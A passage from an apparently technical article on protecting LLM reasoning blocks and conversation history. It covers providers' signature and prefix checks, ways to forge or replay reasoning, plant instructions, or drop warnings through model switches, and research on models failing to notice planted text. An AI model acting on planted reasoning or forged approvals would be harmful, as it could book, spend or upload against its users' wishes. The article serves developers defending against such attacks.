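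An attacker can also add to the end of the history. Anthropic lets a developer insert a turn from another provider's model as text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier blocks stay valid because nothing before them has changed. A client could use the same format to add an invented reply in which the agent promises a refund. Claude's next reasoning block would then be tied to a history that includes the invented reply, so removing that reply later would fail the prefix check, just as removing one of the traveller's real messages would.

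So the check can show that a conversation hasn't changed since Claude last reasoned about it, but the application that assembled the conversation is responsible for whether it was true in the first place.

### Older models and missing reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues credited a stricter check on the conversation and the model for stopping their attacks by the time they published in August. The prefix check that Anthropic documents doesn't explain this, because it arrived three weeks later, on a new model. Most Claude models don't run it, including Haiku 4.5, which the researchers used for decoding. Under the published rules, Haiku 4.5 can still read Opus 4.8's blocks, and the account limit doesn't cover them.

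Anthropic must therefore have changed something else as well. It might have added an undocumented check to the older models, trained them to refuse, or started to filter the requests, but customers can't tell which. Reasoning blocks from Opus 4.8 and its predecessors have no documented protection against a stranger who replays the whole log, so anyone with these blocks in a public log shouldn't assume that the contents are safe.

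The same gap could allow planted instructions. Every Claude model can read Haiku 4.5's blocks, and those blocks can come from any account in good standing. A receiving model that runs the prefix check should reject a moved block, provided the check works on blocks from models that predate it. No documented rule prevents the attack when the receiving model is Opus 4.7, as it was in the August demonstration.

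For the newest models, the remaining way to get the hidden text is to ask for it, using the right model in the right conversation. Anthropic warns that it may refuse requests for the model's internal reasoning on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several others. Since 24 September it has charged for these refusals even when they come before any output, citing few false positives in this category. Distillers therefore pay for failed attempts, as do honest users whose requests the system misclassifies.

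Honest users are more likely to notice the effects of missing reasoning, which the model and account limits remove silently. Suppose the travel agent's reasoning contains a warning that a booking site looks fraudulent, but its visible reply only recommends a different site. If a colleague continues the conversation from an unlinked account, or on a model that can't read the block, the warning disappears and the agent may use the suspicious site.

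An attacker could deliberately switch models to drop that warning. This adds little to what a client can already do, since it could delete the block itself, but a model switch would leave every block in the stored record. Only the response that reported the drop would show that the model had worked without one.

### The end of prefill

Prefill, in which a developer wrote the beginning of Claude's current reply, was a more direct way to attribute words to Claude that it hadn't written. It had ordinary uses, such as starting a reply with an opening bracket so that Claude would produce structured data. Developers could also use it to make Claude continue as if it had agreed to something when it hadn't.

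Claude 4.6 and later models, as well as Mythos Preview, reject prefilled replies. Claude 4.6 came out in early 2026, before Green's replays and the August paper, so the change wasn't a response to either. It closed a route that neither the signature nor the prefix check covers, because a prefilled reply is plain text that comes after all the reasoning blocks.

A client can still invent an earlier reply from Claude and follow it with a new user message. Claude must then respond to the invented text and can disown it, whereas with prefill it had to continue from mid-sentence. At least on these models, outside researchers can also no longer write the start of Claude's current reply to test whether it notices.

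### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI now returns encrypted reasoning by default when a client works without stored responses, whereas developers used to have to ask for it. According to OpenAI's documentation from late November, models can reuse reasoning only within the same family. For instance, GPT-5.6 models can't use GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the server leaves it out if the customer switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

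A developer could easily miss that the server has omitted incompatible reasoning. Each response reports whether the model was set to use reasoning from all turns or only from the current one, but the server omits incompatible reasoning even under the "all turns" setting. Developers therefore can't use that field to confirm that the model received a particular block.

OpenAI's organisation check, known from the error that Kankute and colleagues reported, did not stop Panfilov and colleagues from decoding strangers' blocks in July. OpenAI later said it had fixed decryption across conversations, without specifying which edits developers can make to a conversation. For that, its guide to compaction refers them to guidance called "Keep the prefix unchanged". The title suggests that editing old messages can make developers lose the reasoning on OpenAI's models too, but it doesn't by itself establish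 that the server rejects or drops blocks after an edit, as Anthropic's does.

Google's check still has documented exceptions for tool calls that Gemini didn't make and for text replies without a signature. A history that passes the check may therefore contain tool calls and replies that Gemini never produced.

The table compares the providers' rules as of early December 2026. Its entries for open-weight models apply when the operator passes the reasoning as plain text, as the *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* thread shows for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

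| Provider and models | Origin of the reasoning | Account | Model | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Verified | Producing account or a linked one | These two only | Prefix check for all accounts |
| Anthropic: Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Verified | Producing account or a linked one | Itself and certain stronger models | Prefix check for accounts created from 31 August |
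| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Verified | No general limit, but blocks from banned accounts may fail | Itself and certain other models | Prefix check for accounts created from 31 August |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Verified | No general limit, but newer models may not receive blocks from banned accounts | All Claude models | No documented prefix check |
| OpenAI | Verified | Organisation check, known from error messages | Same family | Company says it fixed decryption in other conversations |
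| Google: Gemini 3 and later | Verified, with documented exceptions | Unclear | Incompatible models don't receive it | Unclear, but the researchers' attacks had stopped working by August |
| Open-weight models with plain-text reasoning | Not verified | No limit | No limit | No check unless the operator adds one |

For Anthropic's models, each row describes the blocks that those models produce, except that the prefix check depends on the model that receives them.

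### Keeping the conversation out of users' hands

Developers must first control who can write to the history. The new checks don't remove the danger that Green described in May, so the travel company should still keep the conversation on its own server and accept only new message text from the browser. The software should discard any reasoning block, tool result or earlier reply that the browser sends.

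Message roles have become another reason to be strict. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a feature, available by June 2026, that lets a developer add instructions partway through a conversation. Claude treats them as system instructions rather than ordinary user text. A traveller who could insert such a message could give the agent orders with the company's authority, without forging any reasoning.

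The company could also leave storage to the provider, through OpenAI's stored responses or Anthropic's message threads. The client would then no longer send old messages with its requests. However, an Anthropic thread expires after five minutes, so it suits a running agent better than a traveller who returns the next day. Customers with zero data retention may not have this choice. Fewer Anthropic customers now have zero data retention, because Anthropic must keep data from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for 30 days unless it authorises an exception.

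Anthropic tells developers to send a file from outside only as a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. This labels the text correctly, but the experiments on role confusion show that a model may not always treat text according to its label.

### Returning blocks and adding to the history

The company should save each response exactly as it arrives and send all of it back, including blocks whose readable field is empty and some that don't look like reasoning. For example, several of the newer Claude models write short progress notes for the user between tool calls, such as a line saying that the flight is available and the agent is about to book it. Each note arrives in a thinking block with its own signature, so a program that displays the notes and then discards them leaves a gap between the remaining blocks.

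Many programs change the prefix without anybody intending to tamper with it. Suppose the travel company puts today's date in its system prompt and rebuilds the prompt for each request. When the date changes at midnight, every reasoning block in every open conversation fails the check. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, one client edit to an early turn can invalidate the reasoning in every later turn.

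The remedy is to add new information at the end and leave the old text alone. The company can keep yesterday's date in the system prompt and add a system message with today's date. To offer hotel bookings halfway through a conversation, it can announce the new tool in a later message instead of editing the original list. Anthropic has this feature in beta. For a reminder that should apply only to the current turn, Anthropic offers a system message that Claude stops receiving when the user next writes. The message stays in the stored history, so the prefix doesn't change.

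These habits also save money, because the server can reuse its earlier work on an unchanged prefix. Developers who already arranged their requests to benefit from this may have little to change.

### Noticing when reasoning is missing

A dropped reasoning block often causes no error, so developers have to check for it. Anthropic's responses can include a field listing the blocks the server dropped or let through, if the client sends the header that enables it. Developers should record this field alongside any change of model or account. Otherwise, if an agent's performance drops suddenly after a switch, they might mistake the effect of dropped blocks for a fault in the new model.

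The client should not delete reasoning blocks that the current model can't use. Anthropic advises sending the full history every time, since the server filters it and a later model may be able to read those blocks. The reasoning is lost permanently only if the client deletes it.

Even if the company keeps perfect records, it can't guarantee that a particular piece of reasoning will be available later. If the agent has to remember that a site looked fraudulent, the warning belongs in the visible conversation or in the company's own database. Text stored there survives a change of provider, and an employee can check it.

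### Removing secrets and injected text

Anthropic requires developers to remove every reasoning block after a secret first appears, because later reasoning may repeat it. If the traveller gives a passport number when confirming the booking, the company can keep blocks A and B but must delete block C. Once the company edits the message before block C, the prefix check makes that block unusable, but the block may still contain the number and would keep it in every stored copy of the conversation.

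The same rule applies to injected text. If the company discovers that an airline's flight description in the search results imitated the agent's reasoning, it should remove the description and blocks B and C, which came after it and may repeat its argument. The rule doesn't cover the agent's visible recommendation, which may also depend on the false description, so the company should check the recommendation too or restart the conversation from before the search.

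Before publishing a log, the company should remove all the reasoning blocks. The account limit gives some protection to recent Claude blocks, but only while Anthropic's server enforces it, and a published file can circulate for years. For OpenAI's models, the company should also remove the encrypted compaction items that the server returns when it shortens a conversation. These items carry forward important information and reasoning, and the company can't read them to check for personal data such as a passport number.

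### When compaction breaks the check

Anthropic expects client-side compaction to be the most common reason developers have to change their software. In the travel example, suppose the company's own program shortens the conversation before sending the traveller's question about the cheaper flight, summarising the first turn and keeping the second word for word.

| Original items | What the client now sends |
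|---|---|
| 1: instructions and tools | Unchanged |
| 2–7: the first turn, including blocks A and B | One message containing a summary |
| 8: instruction to book the flight | Unchanged |
| 9: block C | Unchanged |
| 10–12: booking call, confirmation and reply | Unchanged |
| 13: question about the cheaper flight | Unchanged |

Block C is unchanged, but it used to follow the whole first turn and now follows a summary. It therefore fails the prefix check on Fable 5.2, and the traveller gets no answer. The server can't assume the change is harmless, because the summary could misstate the price limit or leave out an instruction.

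The company can resume the conversation in two ways. It can turn on the setting that drops failed blocks, for this request and every later one. Or it can delete block C and any reasoning after it, and leave the deleted blocks out from then on. Either way, Claude loses the reasoning behind the booking. That matters little here because the seat is already booked, but an agent partway through a complicated task might repeat hours of work.

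For a lasting fix, the company can let Anthropic's server write the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends compaction on demand, which was in beta in late 2026. The client requests a summary of the older turns and receives a compaction block. It replaces the summarised messages with this block, at the front of the conversation before the recent turns. The reasoning in those recent turns can remain valid, as long as the request meets Anthropic's conditions for keeping it. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that a strict conversation check would break compaction, and Anthropic has tried to make the two work together in this way.

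A company that doesn't need the recent turns word for word has two simpler options. Its own program can summarise the entire history, which leaves no old reasoning blocks to fail the check. Or it can let the server compact the conversation automatically at a certain length. Automatic compaction never triggers the error by itself, but if the company then puts recent turns back in, it has to remove their reasoning or let the server drop it.

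None of these methods keeps block B, the first-turn block that contained the agent's actual reason for rejecting the cheaper flight. Claude's answer to the traveller now depends on whether the summary mentions the 35-minute connection. The default summary might leave it out, so the company may want to write its own summarising instructions and ask for the reason behind each rejected flight.

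## 2026: how much a model should trust its purported earlier reasoning

Even if the travel company does all of this, a bad reasoning block may still reach its agent. The server has accepted the block, so the model receives the text as its own earlier thinking. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on how the model should treat such text.

### Published rules

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes the values and conduct the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to trust each information channel only as far as its security warrants, and never to assume that a channel is completely secure. Channels that only Claude can write to are usually safer than those that users or developers can write to. Claude's own reasoning is among the safer channels because it is hard, though not impossible, for others to tamper with.

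The constitution also covers approvals that another AI agent relays to Claude. If that agent has no authority to approve the action, Claude should treat its message as a report that someone approved the action, and check that report against other information before doing anything consequential, especially anything harmful or irreversible.

The constitution gives no procedure for handling a particular trace that looks wrong. It also requires Claude to judge how secure the channel is, which Claude is badly placed to do because the answer depends on facts outside the text. For example, the prefix check on Opus 5.5 runs only for newer accounts, and the decrypted reasoning looks the same whether or not the check ran.

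OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's messages are at the bottom, with "No Authority". Hidden reasoning has no rank of its own, but OpenAI defines it as a message the model generates, so it presumably belongs with the assistant's messages.

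OpenAI defines assistant messages as text sampled from the model, but also lets developers send assistant messages that the model never generated. The label therefore doesn't prove who wrote the text. This matters less than it might, because instructions in assistant messages don't bind the model, no matter who wrote them.

The chain of command ranks text by authority, but text without authority can still be true. If block B contains the observation that the cheapest itinerary leaves 35 minutes to change planes, its rank doesn't determine whether the agent should believe it. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that can't tell where an instruction came from should lean towards asking the user before any consequential action. The chain of command has no comparable rule for a doubtful conclusion in the model's own reasoning.

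OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so a model's earlier messages presumably still carry no authority.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, describes the section's main rules. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent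 pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

Applying these rules to hidden reasoning is a natural extension, because much of a reasoning trace is inference. For example, Block C's conclusion that the traveller has agreed to the price is an interpretation of the traveller's message. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so none of this predicts what a model will do.

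### Continuing from the reasoning as its own

One policy is for the model to continue from whatever is in its reasoning section. Neither company recommends this without limits, so it is best treated as a theoretical option, although most models did something close to this in the experiments with inserted reasoning.

There is a good argument for deferring to the server, which can check a block's origin when the model can't. A model that overrules the server replaces a reliable test with its own poor judgment. When Napa and colleagues inserted a step that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning before it, the models' accuracy at detecting changes fell well below the 50% expected by chance. An agent that acted on such suspicions would throw away a lot of good work, and long tasks depend on building on earlier conclusions.

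The drawback is that one altered step can introduce errors into later ones. Suppose somebody changes the price limit in block A from €300 to €3,000, and the server doesn't catch it. The agent finds a €2,400 flight, reasons in block B that this is well under the limit, and recommends it. Block B is genuine but repeats the false limit. By the tenth block, nine earlier passages agree with one another because of a single edit. If the company later finds and deletes block A, the false limit remains in the other blocks.

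The argument from the server's check also depends on how reliable the check is. It is strong for a conversation on Fable 5.2, but it doesn't apply to the hospital with the Qwen agent if the hospital doesn't authenticate the stored reasoning.

### Weighing it as evidence

The second policy, Anthropic's, is to treat earlier reasoning as evidence and give it more weight when the channel is harder to tamper with. Under this policy, the hospital's agent can be warier than the travel company's. An agent can also consider what the reasoning contains, since some contents are much more likely in an altered trace than in a genuine one.

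The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1 trace in 10,000 is altered. An instruction to upload a file, with nothing in the visible conversation to explain it, appears in 1 in 10 altered traces and 1 in a million genuine ones. Out of 100 million traces:

| | Altered | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Traces with an unexplained upload instruction | 1,000 | About 100 |
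| Traces without one | 9,000 | About 99,989,900 |

In general:

odds that the trace is altered = odds before reading it × (rate of the instruction in altered traces / rate in genuine traces)

The odds that a trace containing the instruction was altered are about 1/10,000 × (0.1 / 0.000001) = 10, or 10 to 1. That is about a 91% chance, even though tampering is very rare overall.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The odds would fall to about 1 to 10 if a server-side check removed 99% of the altered traces before they reached the model, or if the agent's ordinary work made unexplained uploads a hundred times more common in genuine traces. A model cannot measure these rates from inside a conversation.

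The agent may not need precise estimates. Suppose a wrong upload would cost the company €10,000 and asking the user costs €1 of somebody's time. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong upload is above 1 in 10,000. At odds of 1 to 10, the chance is about 9% and the expected loss about €900, so the agent should ask. The estimate would have to be too high by a factor of several hundred to change the decision.

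The bottom row of the table is less encouraging. Nine in ten altered traces contain no such instruction, and a model that weighs the evidence correctly will continue from them, because almost all traces without one are genuine. The policy catches conspicuous tampering, but it would rarely catch a changed price limit.

A developer could tell the model how secure its reasoning channel is, but this alone may not help much. Ye's system-prompt warning about imitated reasoning hardly reduced the success of the forgeries. The model also has to be able to apply the information to the passage it is reading, which may take training.

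### Working it out again

A model could instead redo the reasoning behind a consequential action before taking it. Neither set of rules requires this. OpenAI's rule on doubtful instructions comes closest, but it has the model ask a person.

This policy is attractive because nobody has to decide whether the old trace is authentic. If the travel agent rereads the traveller's messages and the search results just before booking, it can find the €300 limit whatever block A contains. Rereading also lets the agent correct its own mistakes, which are probably far more common than tampering.

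Yang and colleagues found that models often follow reasoning they can recognise as useless, so a model that redoes a calculation with the old trace still in its input may reach the old conclusion again. A developer would do better to give only the visible messages to a fresh copy of the model and compare the results. This comparison does not help if the attacker has also changed the visible messages.

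The cost depends on how often the model does it. Take an agent, again with invented numbers, that works through 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each. If it relies on its earlier reasoning, it writes 50,000 tokens. If it redoes everything at every step, it writes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

or about 25 times as many. If it redoes everything only before two consequential actions, at steps 25 and 50, the total is 123,000, or about two and a half times as many. That may be a reasonable price for moving money or deleting data, but hardly for choosing a search term.

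The loss of continuity is harder to measure. If two flights are about equally good, an agent that compares them again may switch to the one it first rejected, perhaps after booking a hotel to suit the other. The change wouldn't be a sign of tampering, because models often give different answers to the same close question.

These policies can be combined. An agent could continue from its earlier reasoning for low-stakes, reversible steps, examine anything unusual more closely, and recheck the facts before an action it can't undo. It would still have to judge which actions are consequential, and an attacker would try to influence that judgement too.

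### Permission has to come from the user or developer

An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by never treating its earlier reasoning alone as permission to do something. Permission comes from an act by the user or developer. If a trace records that the traveller agreed to a price, the agent can look for the agreement itself in the traveller's message.

In the original conversation, the agent finds the instruction to book the €240 flight. Somebody has copied block C into the second traveller's conversation, where the agent finds only a question about what flights cost. It shouldn't book, even though block C is authentic, and it reaches that decision without detecting the copy. The same rule helps when nobody has tampered with anything and the model has mistaken "that looks good" for an instruction to buy.

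OpenAI's 2025 text supports this. It requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user, including how much money it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The agent may not exceed that scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or developer can widen it. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and waits for the user to agree before booking anything.

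OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the maximum cost and the permitted tools. The travel company could then enforce the limit outside the model. If the recorded limit is €300 and the booking tool checks it, the tool would reject a €3,000 booking even if someone had planted the conclusion that the traveller will pay that much.

The reorganised version gives attackers one more permission to fake. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the top level of authority, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He reports that Claude Opus considered this no real change, given what users could already do. Still, an attacker could plant reasoning in which the user has waived the usual caution. The agent should look for the waiver in the user's own messages, as it would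 for any other permission.

An agent needs less proof to act on reasoning that makes it more careful. If a trace warns that a booking site looks fraudulent, the agent can use another site without anybody's approval, and a false warning will usually cost the traveller a few euros. There are exceptions, since a planted warning could steer every traveller away from one airline or persuade a monitoring agent not to send an urgent alert.

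The rule doesn't help when the attacker can also write the traveller's messages, or when a planted conclusion stays within what the traveller allowed, such as recommending the worse of two flights under €300. It may also make the agent ask for approval again after compaction, if only a summary of the original approval is left. OpenAI warns that users who face too many trivial confirmations may start approving everything out of habit.

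### Tests of whether models question earlier turns

Researchers have mostly tested whether models recognise text they didn't write, which is only part of handling it properly. No experiment described here planted a false claim of approval and measured whether the model checked it against the user's messages.

In one test, Wang and colleagues invented a complete reply in which Claude appeared to have already answered a question about its preferences, then asked it for one final answer. By their percentages, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in about a third of cases. When they asked who had written the reply, it recognized that the reply was not its own in only about 9% of cases, compared with about 35% for inserted reasoning.

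Models deny writing earlier turns far more often when the content is harmful. Developers sometimes test whether a model will continue seriously harmful behavior by giving it a record in which it has already begun. Wang and colleagues asked models afterwards whether they had written the earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these records. The researchers had no genuine records of Opus 4.5 behaving this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny harmful messages it had actually written. The harmful content may have been the main clue that the messages weren't its own. An instruction to back up presentation files, like the one planted in the August demonstration, would provide no such clue.

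On harmless records, Opus 4.5 was good at recognizing its own programming sessions but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to identify a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. This bias could make it harder for an agent to correct its mistakes. If the travel agent books the wrong date and then concludes that someone else wrote the reasoning behind the booking, it may investigate tampering instead of changing the ticket.

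False alarms could be a problem even if they were rare. Wang and colleagues measured none for Opus 4.5 in the preference test, but the full set has only 1,527 questions, too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If that were the true rate, then in the earlier example of 100 million traces, the model would correctly flag about 3,500 of the 10,000 altered traces and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine ones. Roughly three in four alarms would be false. That would be acceptable if the agent responded to an alarm by asking the user a quick question, but not if it discarded hours of work.

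A model may also react to foreign text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain open-weight models were about the next token as they read different replies. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. It is low when the model strongly expects one particular token. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of the other four, even when the replies sounded alike. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

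When asked, models could also report that someone had prefilled a reply, but they did so through a different internal mechanism that became active only just before they answered. This may help explain why models seldom object to planted text unless asked about it. The tests covered ordinary replies, not hidden reasoning.

Companies don't routinely publish results on whether their models question earlier turns they didn't write. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes sections on prompt injection and on how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, but none devoted to this behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Those attacks usually come from outside the reasoning section, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat a command inside its reasoning.

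Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track whether models notice planted text. Their main worry is that a model that can tell somebody else wrote the misconduct in a test record may behave better in the test than it would after misconduct of its own. A security team at the travel company, however, would want the model to be as good as possible at noticing planted text. The permission rule suits both purposes better, because a model that follows it should refuse to continue an unauthorised action regardless of who it believes started it.
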